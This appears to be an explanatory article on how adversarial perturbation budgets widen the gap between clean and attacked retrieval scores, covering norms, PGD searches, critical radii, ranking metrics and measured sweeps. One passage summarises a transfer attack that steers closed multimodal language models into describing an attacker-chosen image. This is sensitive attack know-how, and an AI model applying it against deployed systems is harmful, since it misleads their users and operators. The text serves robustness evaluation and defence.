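# How adversarial perturbation budgets widen the gap between clean and attacked ranking scores, and how to read that gap at different cutoffs

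## What are a perturbation budget, an attacked score and a ranking cutoff?

Information retrieval systems, such as web search engines, image-matching services and music recommenders, search a large collection for items that answer a request. They return a ranked list with the best match first, and researchers score them by how high the right item ranks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as faint noise added to a photograph, computed to make the system fail. Such an attack lowers the ranking score. The size of the drop depends on the perturbation budget, which is how much the attacker may change the input, and on the cutoff, which is how many places at the top of the list count towards the score.

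### How a retrieval model ranks

Most current retrieval models for images and sound, and many for text, rank by distance. A neural network f turns each item into an embedding, a vector that may be thousands of numbers long, and training places items that belong together close to each other. The system embeds its whole collection, the gallery, in advance. When a query q arrives, the system embeds it too and sorts the gallery by distance from f(q). Candidate c₁ ranks above candidate c₂ if ‖f(q) − f(c₁)‖ < ‖f(q) − f(c₂)‖, in the notation of *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020). Text retrievers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, instead of distance (Velev and Spitz, 2026, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*).

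In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) measured attacks on visual place recognition, in which a robot or car takes a photograph and a model looks for the most similar image in a database of pictures with known locations. The answer is right if the nearest database image comes from within 25 metres of the camera's true position. An attacker who alters the photograph moves its vector, f(q), but not the gallery vectors. This shifts all the distances a little, and the right image loses first place as soon as one wrong image is nearer.

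### The budget and the norm that measures it

Write x for the original input and δ for the change, so that the model receives x + δ. The budget ε caps the size of δ, and "size" needs a definition. Two are common for images:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change taken as a whole: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to the range 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to eight steps. For example, a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

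An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change across all pixel values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and a change that uses the full 8/255 on each of them has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, allows a change of about a third of one brightness step per value, though the attacker may also concentrate the change on a few pixels. Values of ε under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. In one table in *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, reduced accuracy slightly more than an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, to 68.3% compared with 69.3%.

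The attacked score A_K(ε) is the score at cutoff K when every input has undergone the worst change of size ε or less, measured in the chosen norm. The clean score, A_K(0), is the score with no change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines the matching score for classifiers as the share of inputs that stay correct under every perturbation within the budget, and plots it over all budgets to get a curve. For retrieval, this robustness curve plots A_K(ε) against ε for one model, one metric and one kind of attack.

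### The same number in different units

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse and colleagues (2020) point out that a statement about robustness needs both a distance function, such as a norm, and a scale, and that authors at the time mostly picked a threshold without giving reasons. The scale depends on where in the system the budget applies.

The budget in the example above is ε = 8 on raw pixels from 0 to 255, and 0.031 on pixels from 0 to 1. Many networks also normalise their input by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which for the usual image statistics is about 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 in the three colour channels. Kira and colleagues set their budget of 0.0685 in that normalised space and convert it back to pixels, which gives 0.0685 × 0.229, or 4/255. Anyone who mistook 0.0685 for a pixel budget would get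 about 17/255 and think the attack four times as large as it was.

A budget can also apply to the embedding itself. In that case ε has no fixed visual or audible meaning, and how large a given ε is depends on the length of the vectors. A shift of 0.5 is big among vectors of length 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart, but negligible among vectors of length 100. For text, the budget is usually a count of edits, so the smallest possible change is ε = 1, meaning one altered character or word. Plotting a text model's curve and an image model's curve on the same ε axis would therefore be meaningless.

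Some attacks have no ε. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) tested one attack that adds bounded noise to a recording and another that generates a new recording of the same kind of sound, such as a different gunshot. The second attack has no original recording to measure a distance from, so its results cannot be plotted against ε on a robustness curve.

### How attackers search, and what they want

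Nobody can check every possible δ, so researchers search for a damaging one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presented PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD repeatedly moves each input value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, then projects the result back into the budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping any change larger than ε. A rank has no useful gradient because it jumps between whole numbers, so attacks on retrieval work on distances instead. Kira and colleagues increase the distance to the nearest correct image minus the distance to the nearest wrong one, then check the true ranking against the full database. Because the search can miss the worst δ, a measured attacked score is an upper limit on the real A_K(ε), and a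 weak search makes a model look better than it is.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tested model's parameters and computes gradients on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and applies it to the tested one. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) compared the two on an earlier generation of networks in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*. They computed a single noise pattern on a retrieval model built on ResNet-101, and it lowered that model's score by 68% on average. The score of another model, which shared the ResNet design and differed only in its last pooling step, also fell by 68%. The same pattern lowered the score of a model built on AlexNet, an older and quite different network, by only 14%. A transfer result therefore means little unless the reader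 knows how closely the two models are related.

An attacker may also aim for either demotion, which pushes the correct item out of the top K, or promotion, which pulls an item of the attacker's choice into it. Zhou and colleagues describe a seller who retouches a product photo to rank it higher, or a competitor's photo to rank it lower. Both attacks change gallery items, but someone between the user and the search engine could alter the query instead. Promotion is generally harder because the chosen item has to beat nearly everything in the gallery, while demotion succeeds once any K wrong items rank above the correct one. Unless the text says otherwise, "attack" here means demotion through a changed query.

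### Ranking metrics and what one lost place costs

Let Q be the set of test queries and rank_q the place of the highest-ranked correct item for query q. Recall at K, in the sense used here, is the share of queries with a correct item in the first K places:

R@K = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[rank_q ≤ K]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The name is a trap. In classical retrieval, recall means the fraction of all correct items that the list contains. If a query has five correct answers and one of them is in first place, R@1 as defined here is 1 and classical recall at 1 is 0.2. *STIR* (2023) notes that image-retrieval papers often report a "Recall@1" close to 1 on data with several correct answers per query, which classical recall could never reach. Text researchers tend to keep the two apart: Velev and Spitz call the first one Success@k, and *LegalMALR* (2026), on searching Chinese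 statutes, calls it HitRate@K. For an attacker the difference is large. Pushing one of five correct items off the list lowers classical recall at once, but R@K does not move until all five are gone.

Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for a lower place:

MRR@K = (1/|Q|) Σ_q (1/rank_q if rank_q ≤ K, otherwise 0)

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) counts every relevant item in the top K and discounts each by the logarithm of its place. If rel_i is the relevance grade of the item at place i,

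DCG@K = Σ_{i=1..K} (2^{rel_i} − 1) / log₂(i + 1), and nDCG@K = DCG@K / IDCG@K

where IDCG@K is the DCG of the best possible ordering. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, tie the common choice of K = 10 to the ten results on the first page of a desktop search engine.

Mean average precision (MAP) averages over all the correct items of a query. With P_q@i for the share of the first i results that are correct, R_q for the number of correct items, and rel_i now simply 1 or 0,

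AP_q = (1/R_q) Σ_i P_q@i · rel_i, and MAP = (1/|Q|) Σ_q AP_q

MAP normally has no explicit cutoff; in practice evaluators stop at about the thousandth place.

When a query has exactly one correct item, reciprocal rank and average precision both equal 1/rank, and nDCG equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), if the item ranks within the cutoff. An attack that pushes the item down one place increases the rank in these formulas by 1.

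| Slip of the correct item | Loss in R@1 | Loss in R@10 | Loss in MRR@10 | Loss in nDCG@10 | Loss in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From place 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.5 |
| From place 10 to 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.009 |

R@K changes only when a correct item crosses the cutoff, and the query then loses its full point. An attack that moved every correct item from first place to second would take R@1 from 100% to zero and leave R@10 unchanged. MRR@10 and nDCG@10 fall both when a correct item drops from first to second and when it drops from tenth to eleventh. The first drop lowers MRR@10 five times as much as the second, but lowers nDCG@10 only about 1.3 times as much. Velev and Spitz use MRR@10 for the web-search set MS MARCO, nDCG@10 for the multi-domain collection BEIR and Success@5 for the forum-based LoTTE, so the same attack can look mild or severe depending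 on the benchmark.

The rule for scoring misses also matters. *LegalMALR* assigns rank K + 1 to a query with no correct item in the top K, so a miss at K = 10 scores 1/11 instead of 0. Under that rule, when the first correct item slips from rank 10 to rank 11, the query's score falls by 0.009 instead of 0.1.

### The gap, and how it relates to the attack success rate

The absolute gap is the clean score minus the attacked score, in percentage points:

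G_K(ε) = A_K(0) − A_K(ε)

The relative gap, G_K(ε)/A_K(0), is the share of the clean score A_K(0) that the attack removes. Li and colleagues call it the dropping rate.

Absolute and relative gaps can give quite different impressions. Kira and colleagues trained a version of the place-recognition model SuperVLAD to resist attack. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, its R@1 fell from 90.7% to 50.1% on Pitts30k, a set of street views, and from 59.4% to 14.8% on the multi-city set MSLS. The absolute gaps are close, at 40.6 and 44.6 points, but the relative gaps are 45% and 75%, mainly because the model's clean score was lower on MSLS.

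Attack papers often report a third figure, the attack success rate at K (ASR@K): of the queries that were right at cutoff K when clean, the share that the attack makes wrong. For R@K this equals the relative gap, on one condition. Suppose that C of N queries are right when clean, that the attack breaks B of them, and that H queries which were wrong when clean come out right after the perturbation. Then

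A_K(0) = C/N and A_K(ε) = (C − B + H)/N, so the relative gap is (B − H)/C, while ASR@K = B/C.

The relative gap and ASR@K are equal exactly when H = 0. The definition of the attacked score guarantees that H = 0, because a change of size zero is always within the budget, so a query that fails when clean also counts as failing under attack. Its critical radius, the smallest change that makes it fail, is zero. If 800 of 1,000 queries succeed when clean and the attack breaks 600 of those, the attacked score is 20%, the absolute gap is 60 points, and the relative gap and ASR@K are both 75%.

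Measured figures can differ from this. If the experimenters perturb all the queries, a few that failed when clean may become hits by luck. In the example, ten such hits would raise the attacked score to 21% and reduce the relative gap to 73.75%, while ASR@K would stay at 75%. Computing the clean and attacked scores on different queries can have a larger effect. Kira and colleagues compute clean R@1 on all queries, but because attacks are slow, they attack at most 1,000 per dataset, and only queries that have a correct answer in the database. This mismatch makes the gaps calculated above uncertain.

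The denominator of an attack success rate (ASR) also needs checking, because it can depend on the type of attack. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide by the inputs the model answered correctly before the attack for untargeted attacks, which only have to cause an error. For targeted attacks, which have to produce a chosen answer, they divide by all inputs. Torp and colleagues do the same at each cutoff in audio retrieval, so only their untargeted ASR@10 is comparable with a relative gap in R@10. Even an untargeted ASR does not equal the relative gap in MRR, nDCG or MAP, because an item can drop in the ranking and lower these scores without leaving the top K.

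Any figure a paper reports applies to one value of ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that the success rate is highly sensitive to this value, and that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another.

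## Why does the gap grow with the budget?

Every change that fits within a budget of 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so an attacker who can ruin a query at the smaller budget can also ruin it at the larger one. To find how many more queries fail as ε grows, and at which values, we need to know the smallest ε at which each query fails.

### The critical radius of a query

The critical radius of a query q at cutoff K is the size of the smallest change that leaves no correct item in the first K places:

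r_K(q) = min { ‖δ‖ : rank_{q+δ} > K }

Here rank_{q+δ} is the query's rank after the attacker adds δ, and a tie at the cutoff counts as a failure. The radius is zero if the query already fails without a perturbation.

A query survives budget ε exactly when its radius is larger than ε. Counting the survivors gives the attacked score, and subtracting that from the clean score gives the gap:

A_K(ε) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[r_K(q) > ε]

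G_K(ε) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[0 < r_K(q) ≤ ε]

The gap is therefore the share of queries that are correct when clean and have a radius no larger than the budget. Suppose ten queries have radii of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. The clean score is 80%, because the two queries with radius 0 fail even without an attack. At ε = 4 the attacker can also break the queries with radii 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the score falls to 40% and the gap is 40 points. The gap is 60 points at ε = 8 and 70 at ε = 16. From ε = 20 onwards it stays at 80, because every query can be broken.

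Researchers who study classifiers use nearly the same quantity. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) calls it the critical ε of an input, the largest change that provably cannot cause a mistake. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) computes guaranteed radii for nearest-neighbour image search. It assigns a radius of −1 instead of 0 to queries that it rejects because their retrieval score is already zero, but this does not change the curve.

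The definition also gives a way to draw the curve with less computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each input. The evaluator then sorts the inputs by the size of that change and sweeps a threshold along the list to get the score at every ε. An attack with a fixed budget, such as ordinary PGD, needs a separate run for each point on the curve.

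### What the curve can and cannot do

Against a perfect attacker, the gap never shrinks as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed under one budget is also allowed under a larger one. This holds even though a larger change doesn't always do more damage. A query may fail under a change of size 3 and recover under a larger change in the same direction, but an attacker with a larger budget can still stop at 3.

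The slope of the gap at a given ε is the density of query radii at that ε. If 5% of all queries have radii between 6/255 and 7/255, the gap grows by five points over that interval, however many queries have already failed. With a finite test set, the attacked score falls in steps, dropping by 1/|Q| at each query's radius. For text, ε counts edits, so the steps can occur only at whole numbers.

The gap also cannot exceed the clean score, because queries that already fail without an attack cannot add to it. The gap must therefore flatten as the attacked score approaches zero.

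Under MRR and MAP, a query loses its credit in steps as ε grows, so no single budget marks its failure. If the attacked score uses the worst value each query can reach within ε, it still cannot rise with ε, but its slope no longer shows how many queries fail at each budget. The smallest change that removes every correct item from the top K, r_K, stays the same or grows with K, because a change that removes them from the top ten also removes them from first place. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derived the first guaranteed ℓ2 radius for classifiers' top-k predictions.

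### How the spread of radii shapes the curve

If nearly all radii are small, the score falls sharply at very small budgets. If they cluster around a middle value, the score stays nearly flat at first, then falls steeply, then levels off near zero. If they vary widely, the score declines slowly as the budget grows.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) constructs an extreme case in which a set of points all lie at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary of a simple two-dimensional classifier. In the ℓ2 norm, the error jumps from zero to one at ε = 1. The same points lie at various ℓ∞ distances from the boundary, so in that norm the error rises in steps. A sudden collapse can therefore reflect the norm as much as the model, although for linear classifiers changing the norm only rescales the ε axis.

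Theory gives one reason to expect bunched radii in inputs with many components. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) considers uniformly random strings of n bits and any classifier that errs on 1% of them. When n is large, an attacker can raise the error to 50% by flipping at most 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping at most 2.34√n. For a string of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips, or about 1.2% and 2.3% of the string. For a million bits, it is 1,170 and 2,340 flips, or about 0.1% and 0.2%. If accuracy is plotted against the share of bits flipped, the whole drop therefore moves towards zero as strings get longer. Photographs are not uniformly random strings, though, so the result does not predict the curve of any real retrieval model.

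At the start of the curve, the shape depends on how many queries have only a narrow lead. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured this on the image classifiers of the time in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. For small budgets ε, the gap between clean and attacked accuracy grew roughly as ε^B. With the usual gradient attacks, B was between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling a small budget about doubled the gap. On the large image collection ImageNet, a budget of just 0.2 of one brightness step lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points.

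Cubuk and colleagues explain the growth through the top label's lead, which is its score minus the runner-up's. The attack shrinks this lead at some rate per unit of ε. For small changes, the radius (the smallest ε that changes the top label) is approximately the lead divided by that rate. They found that tiny leads are about as common as slightly larger ones, so the number of radii below ε grows in proportion to ε. With a different attack, which pushes the input towards the label the model considers least likely, growth followed ε raised to a power of 1.8 to 2.5, so it was slower at first. In retrieval, the corresponding lead is the distance to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest correct one.

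The distribution of radii over their full range is less settled. Bosman and colleagues computed radii for 12 small networks that read handwritten digits, using a verifier, a program that proves whether any harmful change exists within a given ε. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test did not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. This distribution has many small radii and a long tail of large ones, so the score falls early and then declines slowly as ε grows. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested approximate radii against an ordinary bell curve, which 25 networks passed and 9 failed. Neither result establishes a general rule, because passing such a test means only that the data did not contradict the assumed shape, and Bosman and colleagues had fewer than 100 test images per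 network. When they trained networks to resist attack, the radii mostly grew, and most of the distributions were no longer log-normal.

Two of their ordinary networks show why the spread of radii matters. At ε = 0.012, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the first network still correctly classified all of the training images it got right without an attack, and the second still correctly classified 93% of its own. At ε = 0.04, those figures fell to 49% and 66%. The curves cross because the first network's radii bunch together between the two budgets, while the second's are more scattered. Results at a single budget would not reveal the crossing, yet 12 of the 22 conference papers surveyed in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gave results for only one.

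### Radii are usually known only within bounds

The radius can be calculated in a few simple cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) calculates it efficiently for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored example, but can only bound it when several neighbours vote. The verifier that Bosman and colleagues used is exact in principle, but they allowed it up to an hour to check one image at one ε, and it cannot handle networks of the size now in use.

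For larger models, an attack establishes only that the radius is at most the size of the smallest harmful change it finds. *Adversarial Frontiers* tightens this upper bound by running many attacks and keeping the smallest harmful change that any of them finds for each input.

A lower bound needs a proof. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derived one for a system that takes an image as the query and ranks texts. The system averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of the image, and the text in first place is then certain to stay there under any change with an ℓ2 length below

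R = σ [Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. S measures how well the embedding withstands the noise, with 1 meaning that it does not move at all. γ is the cosine similarity between the clean embedding and the nearest direction in which another text would draw level, so a query with a narrow lead has a γ close to 1. Take σ = 0.5 and S = 0.95. A γ of 0.6 then guarantees a radius of 0.40, a γ of 0.8 guarantees 0.18, and a γ of 0.9 guarantees nothing.

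The two bounds can be far apart. Xia and colleagues fitted their defence to CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space, and tested it on 2,500 images. They counted an image as protected if the cosine similarity between its clean and attacked embeddings stayed above 0.5. This measure is not a ranking score, but it gives the same kind of curve.

| ℓ2 budget | Protected by proof | Protected against PGD | Protected against APGD |
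|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | – | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | – | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | – | 34.2% | 0.6% |

By ε = 0.75, the proof covered only 0.8% of the images. PGD alone would suggest a median radius between 8 and 16. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, gives a median radius between 4 and 8 for the same model and images.

### Two measured sweeps

*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of image retrieval over a range of attack budgets. The attack alters the query photograph so that its embedding moves towards the opposite of its original direction, away from its former neighbours. The researchers had full access to the model, a ResNet-50, and used ℓ∞ budgets from 2 to 16 brightness steps out of 255. They tested the attack on Market-1501, where the system must find the same pedestrian in pictures from other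 cameras, and on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), where it must find birds of the same species. All scores are percentages.

| ε (out of 255) | Market R@1 | Gap in R@1 | Market mAP | CUB R@1 | Gap in R@1 | CUB mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.56 | 0 | 70.28 | 44.53 | 0 | 19.51 |
| 2 | 82.54 | 6.02 | 63.93 | 39.26 | 5.27 | 17.28 |
| 4 | 53.59 | 34.97 | 38.24 | 26.18 | 18.35 | 11.96 |
| 8 | 11.02 | 77.54 | 7.84 | 7.95 | 36.58 | 4.77 |
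| 12 | 2.64 | 85.92 | 2.03 | 2.97 | 41.56 | 2.51 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 87.88 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 42.72 | 1.72 |

Both R@1 curves are S-shaped. On Market-1501, the score falls by about 3 points per brightness step up to ε = 2, 14 per step between 2 and 4, 11 per step between 4 and 8, and only 2 per step between 8 and 12. In terms of radii, about 11% of the queries have a radius of zero, 6% fail by ε = 2, another 29% by 4, and another 43% by 8. Less than 1% still succeed at the largest budget. On CUB, the curve is also steepest between 2 and 4.

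The gap may grow slowly at small budgets partly because the attack's search is weaker at those budgets. Zheng and colleagues increase the number of steps with the budget, from two or three at ε = 2 to 20 at ε = 16. With more steps, the attack might have succeeded on some of the queries where it failed at ε = 2.

The mAP scores fall in much the same way, but they cannot reach zero because the correct items are still somewhere in the full ranking. A species in the CUB test set has about 59 images among almost 6,000. Even if the attack pushed all of them to the bottom of the list, the average precision would be around 0.5%.

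The same attack on the same pedestrian pictures lowered R@1 much more slowly in a second model, which compares people part by part. Its R@1 fell from 92.70% when clean to 82.33% at ε = 4, 60.57% at 8 and 34.00% at 16. These scores suggest that its radii are larger and more widely spread. That is somewhat uncertain, because a crude one-step attack lowered this model's R@1 to 37.11% at ε = 16, while a multi-step attack, normally the stronger kind, got no lower than 73.04%. Gradient searches evidently worked poorly on this model, so its true R@1 may fall faster than measured.

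Attackers without access to the tested model need larger budgets. When Zheng and colleagues tried their altered queries on a different network, DenseNet-121, at ε = 16, its R@1 fell from 89.96% to 10.24%. R@1 fell to 0.68% on the network they had attacked directly.

A recent transfer sweep, on much larger systems, has a similar shape. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, computed perturbations on three open versions of CLIP and sent the altered images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The aim was to make each model describe a different, chosen image. Another language model compared the descriptions, and a similarity above 0.5 counted as a success. Averaged over the three models and 100 pairs of images, the results were:

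| ℓ∞ budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Attack success rises by 1 point per brightness step up to 4/255, by 6 points per step between 4/255 and 8/255, by 4 per step between 8/255 and 16/255, and by little more than 1 per step after that. These figures are not ranking scores, so they should not be plotted on the same axis as R@1. The attack is also targeted, which makes it closer to promotion than to demotion. Only the pattern carries over, with little success at first, then a steep rise, then a slower one.

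The number of optimisation steps can matter as much as an attack's budget. At 16/255, Yuan and colleagues reached 60.0% with 300 steps but only 29.0% with 50, about the same as with 300 steps at half the budget. Going from 300 to 500 steps added just 2.3 points, so 60.0% is close to the most this method can reach at that budget.

### When the gap seems to narrow

Sometimes a measured gap shrinks as the budget grows. If a model scores 30% at 8/255 and 35% at 16/255 on the same queries, the attack at 16/255 missed changes that worked at 8/255 and were still allowed. One-step attacks are prone to this because they move every pixel by the full ε and can overshoot a smaller change that would have succeeded. An evaluator can remove the rise in score by keeping, for each query, the worst result found at any budget up to ε, but the rise is still a sign that the attack is weak. It is less surprising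 with transfer attacks, since the attacker never optimises against the tested model.

A gap can also be small because the model's clean score was low. At ε = 8, the gap in R@1 was 77.5 points on Market-1501 and 36.6 on CUB, but the relative gaps were close, at 88% and 82%. A model that ranks 1,000 items at random, one of them correct, has a clean R@1 of 0.1%, so its gap cannot exceed 0.1 points.

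The gap stops growing as the attacked score nears zero, because few correct queries are left to break. Between ε = 12 and 16 it widened by only 2 points on Market-1501, where fewer than 3% of the queries were still correct. By then the gap hardly measures robustness, since it mostly reflects the clean score. At ε = 16 it was 87.9 points on Market-1501 and 42.7 on CUB, almost equal to the clean score on each dataset. If the attacked score levels off well above zero, either few queries have radii in that range or the attack has stopped finding the changes that would break them.

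## Why can a very small budget empty the first place?

A budget of 1/255, or one brightness step per colour value, is too small to see. When Kira and colleagues attacked two current place-recognition models with this budget, R@1 fell to at most 0.2% on both, so almost every query had a critical radius of 1/255 or less. The radii are this small because an image has so many values that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the ranking, and because the correct item often leads its nearest competitor by very little.

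### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the input values, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. A change δ then shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker gets the largest shift by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the terms then have the same sign, and the shift is

ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool. The budget per value stays the same however many values the input has, but the shift grows with their number. They showed that even a plain linear model is vulnerable. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% at ε = 0.25, on pixels from 0 to 1.

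A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can shift the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. Random noise that moves each value one step up or down mostly cancels out, so its typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of values, which is about 388 here.

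The same reasoning applies to a ranking. Write p for the embedding of the correct item and n for that of a wrong one. The correct item's lead, measured in squared distance, is

‖f(q) − n‖² − ‖f(q) − p‖² = 2 f(q)·(p − n) + ‖n‖² − ‖p‖²

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of f(q), plus a constant. If the network f is itself nearly linear for small changes to the query, the lead is also roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights w are its gradient. The wrong item then draws level at a budget of about

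r₁ ≈ lead / ‖w‖₁

With the weights above, an attack can erase a lead of 0.36 by changing each value by about 0.6 of a brightness step. Random noise would have to change every value by about 237 steps, nearly the whole range from black to white, for its typical effect to be as large.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random noise on two classifiers that take images of exactly this size. A gradient attack could change the answer for 94% of the images on ResNet-50 and 97% on VGG19. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, with lengths up to ten times that of the smallest successful attack. At least one random change worked for 2.5% of the images on ResNet-50 and 1.4% on VGG19, compared with about 41% on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. A smaller advantage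 over noise on small images is consistent with the argument, although the CIFAR-10 networks were also simpler and chose between only two classes.

### Does the shift grow with the size of the image?

Weights usually start smaller than 0.001 for larger images, because networks typically begin training with random weights that shrink in proportion to 1/√d to keep the size of each neuron's output steady. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had overlooked this, and that the shift should grow with √d instead of d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its number of values, so the same ε would produce twice the shift. They proved the √d growth for many common network designs at the start of training. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary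 and adversarial training, but weakened when they strongly penalised steep gradients.

A recent test on larger images supports the direction of the effect but not the exact rate. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained separate classifiers for each size. They measured the mean squared change that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. The largest size has 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the √d rule predicts that the typical change per value will be about 6 times smaller. For the most robust classifier at each size, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold on pictures of food and more than 20-fold on a task of identifying which AI generator made an image, so the typical change per value fell by factors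 of roughly 2.4 and 4.8. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task, the change per value fell by a factor of about 11.

The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They did find a problem with theorems that derive vulnerability from data spread widely over a high-dimensional space. Their image classes occupied a share of the space that shrank at least exponentially as the number of values grew. For classes that compact, the theorem they examined no longer guarantees that any adversarial example exists.

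*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the role of dimension altogether, arguing that adversarial examples exist wherever the boundary between two classes passes close to the data. In its toy problem, each image is described by two numbers, and infinitely many straight lines can separate the two classes without error. A line that passes close to one class leaves that class easy to attack, even in two dimensions. This fits the formula for r₁, because the radius is small if the score is steep or the lead is small. We have a particular reason to expect small leads in retrieval.

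### Why the nearest competitor is so close

An attacker needs only one wrong item from the whole gallery to overtake the correct one. If the query has a single correct item p, the query's embedding must move by at least

(‖f(q) − n‖² − ‖f(q) − p‖²) / (2‖p − n‖)

for the wrong item n to draw level. This is the distance from f(q) to the plane halfway between p and n. The attacker can pick whichever n is cheapest to bring to the front, so adding an item to the gallery can shrink the critical radius but never enlarge it.

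Suppose each wrong item independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring close enough to the correct item to overtake it within the budget. About 1% of queries would have at least one such item in a gallery of 1,000, 63% in a gallery of 100,000, and nearly all in a gallery of a million.

How much closer the nearest wrong item gets as the gallery grows depends on k, the number of dimensions over which the embeddings really vary. If wrong items are spread evenly around the query, the distance to the nearest one shrinks as N^(−1/k), where N is the gallery size. With k = 20, a gallery ten times as large brings the nearest wrong item only 11% closer. But if the correct item is at distance 0.80, moving the nearest wrong one from 1.00 to 0.89 cuts the lead in squared distance from 0.36 to 0.15. With the pixel weights from the earlier example, the critical radius drops from 0.6 to about 0.26 of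 a brightness step. The division in r₁ combines the two causes. Crowding reduces the lead, and accumulation makes each unit of ε remove more of it.

Real galleries are less regular, but their size affects ranking even without an attacker. In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, Reimers and Gurevych (2020) found that embedding-based text search loses accuracy faster than word matching as the collection grows, and that fewer embedding dimensions raise the chance of irrelevant results. In *As We May Search* (2026), the nDCG@10 of an embedding-based system fell from 0.990 to 0.910 as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Its Recall@10 stayed above 0.9 at every size below 100,000. The relevant documents were mostly still in the top ten, along with a larger number of plausible but irrelevant ones.

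Even a small gallery doesn't protect a model if slight changes to an image can shift its scores enough. *ARIA* (2022) tested systems that trace a picture found online back to its original in a trusted database. With only 500 distractors (extra wrong images), an attack with a tiny ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced an undefended model's top-1 recall to 0.0%.

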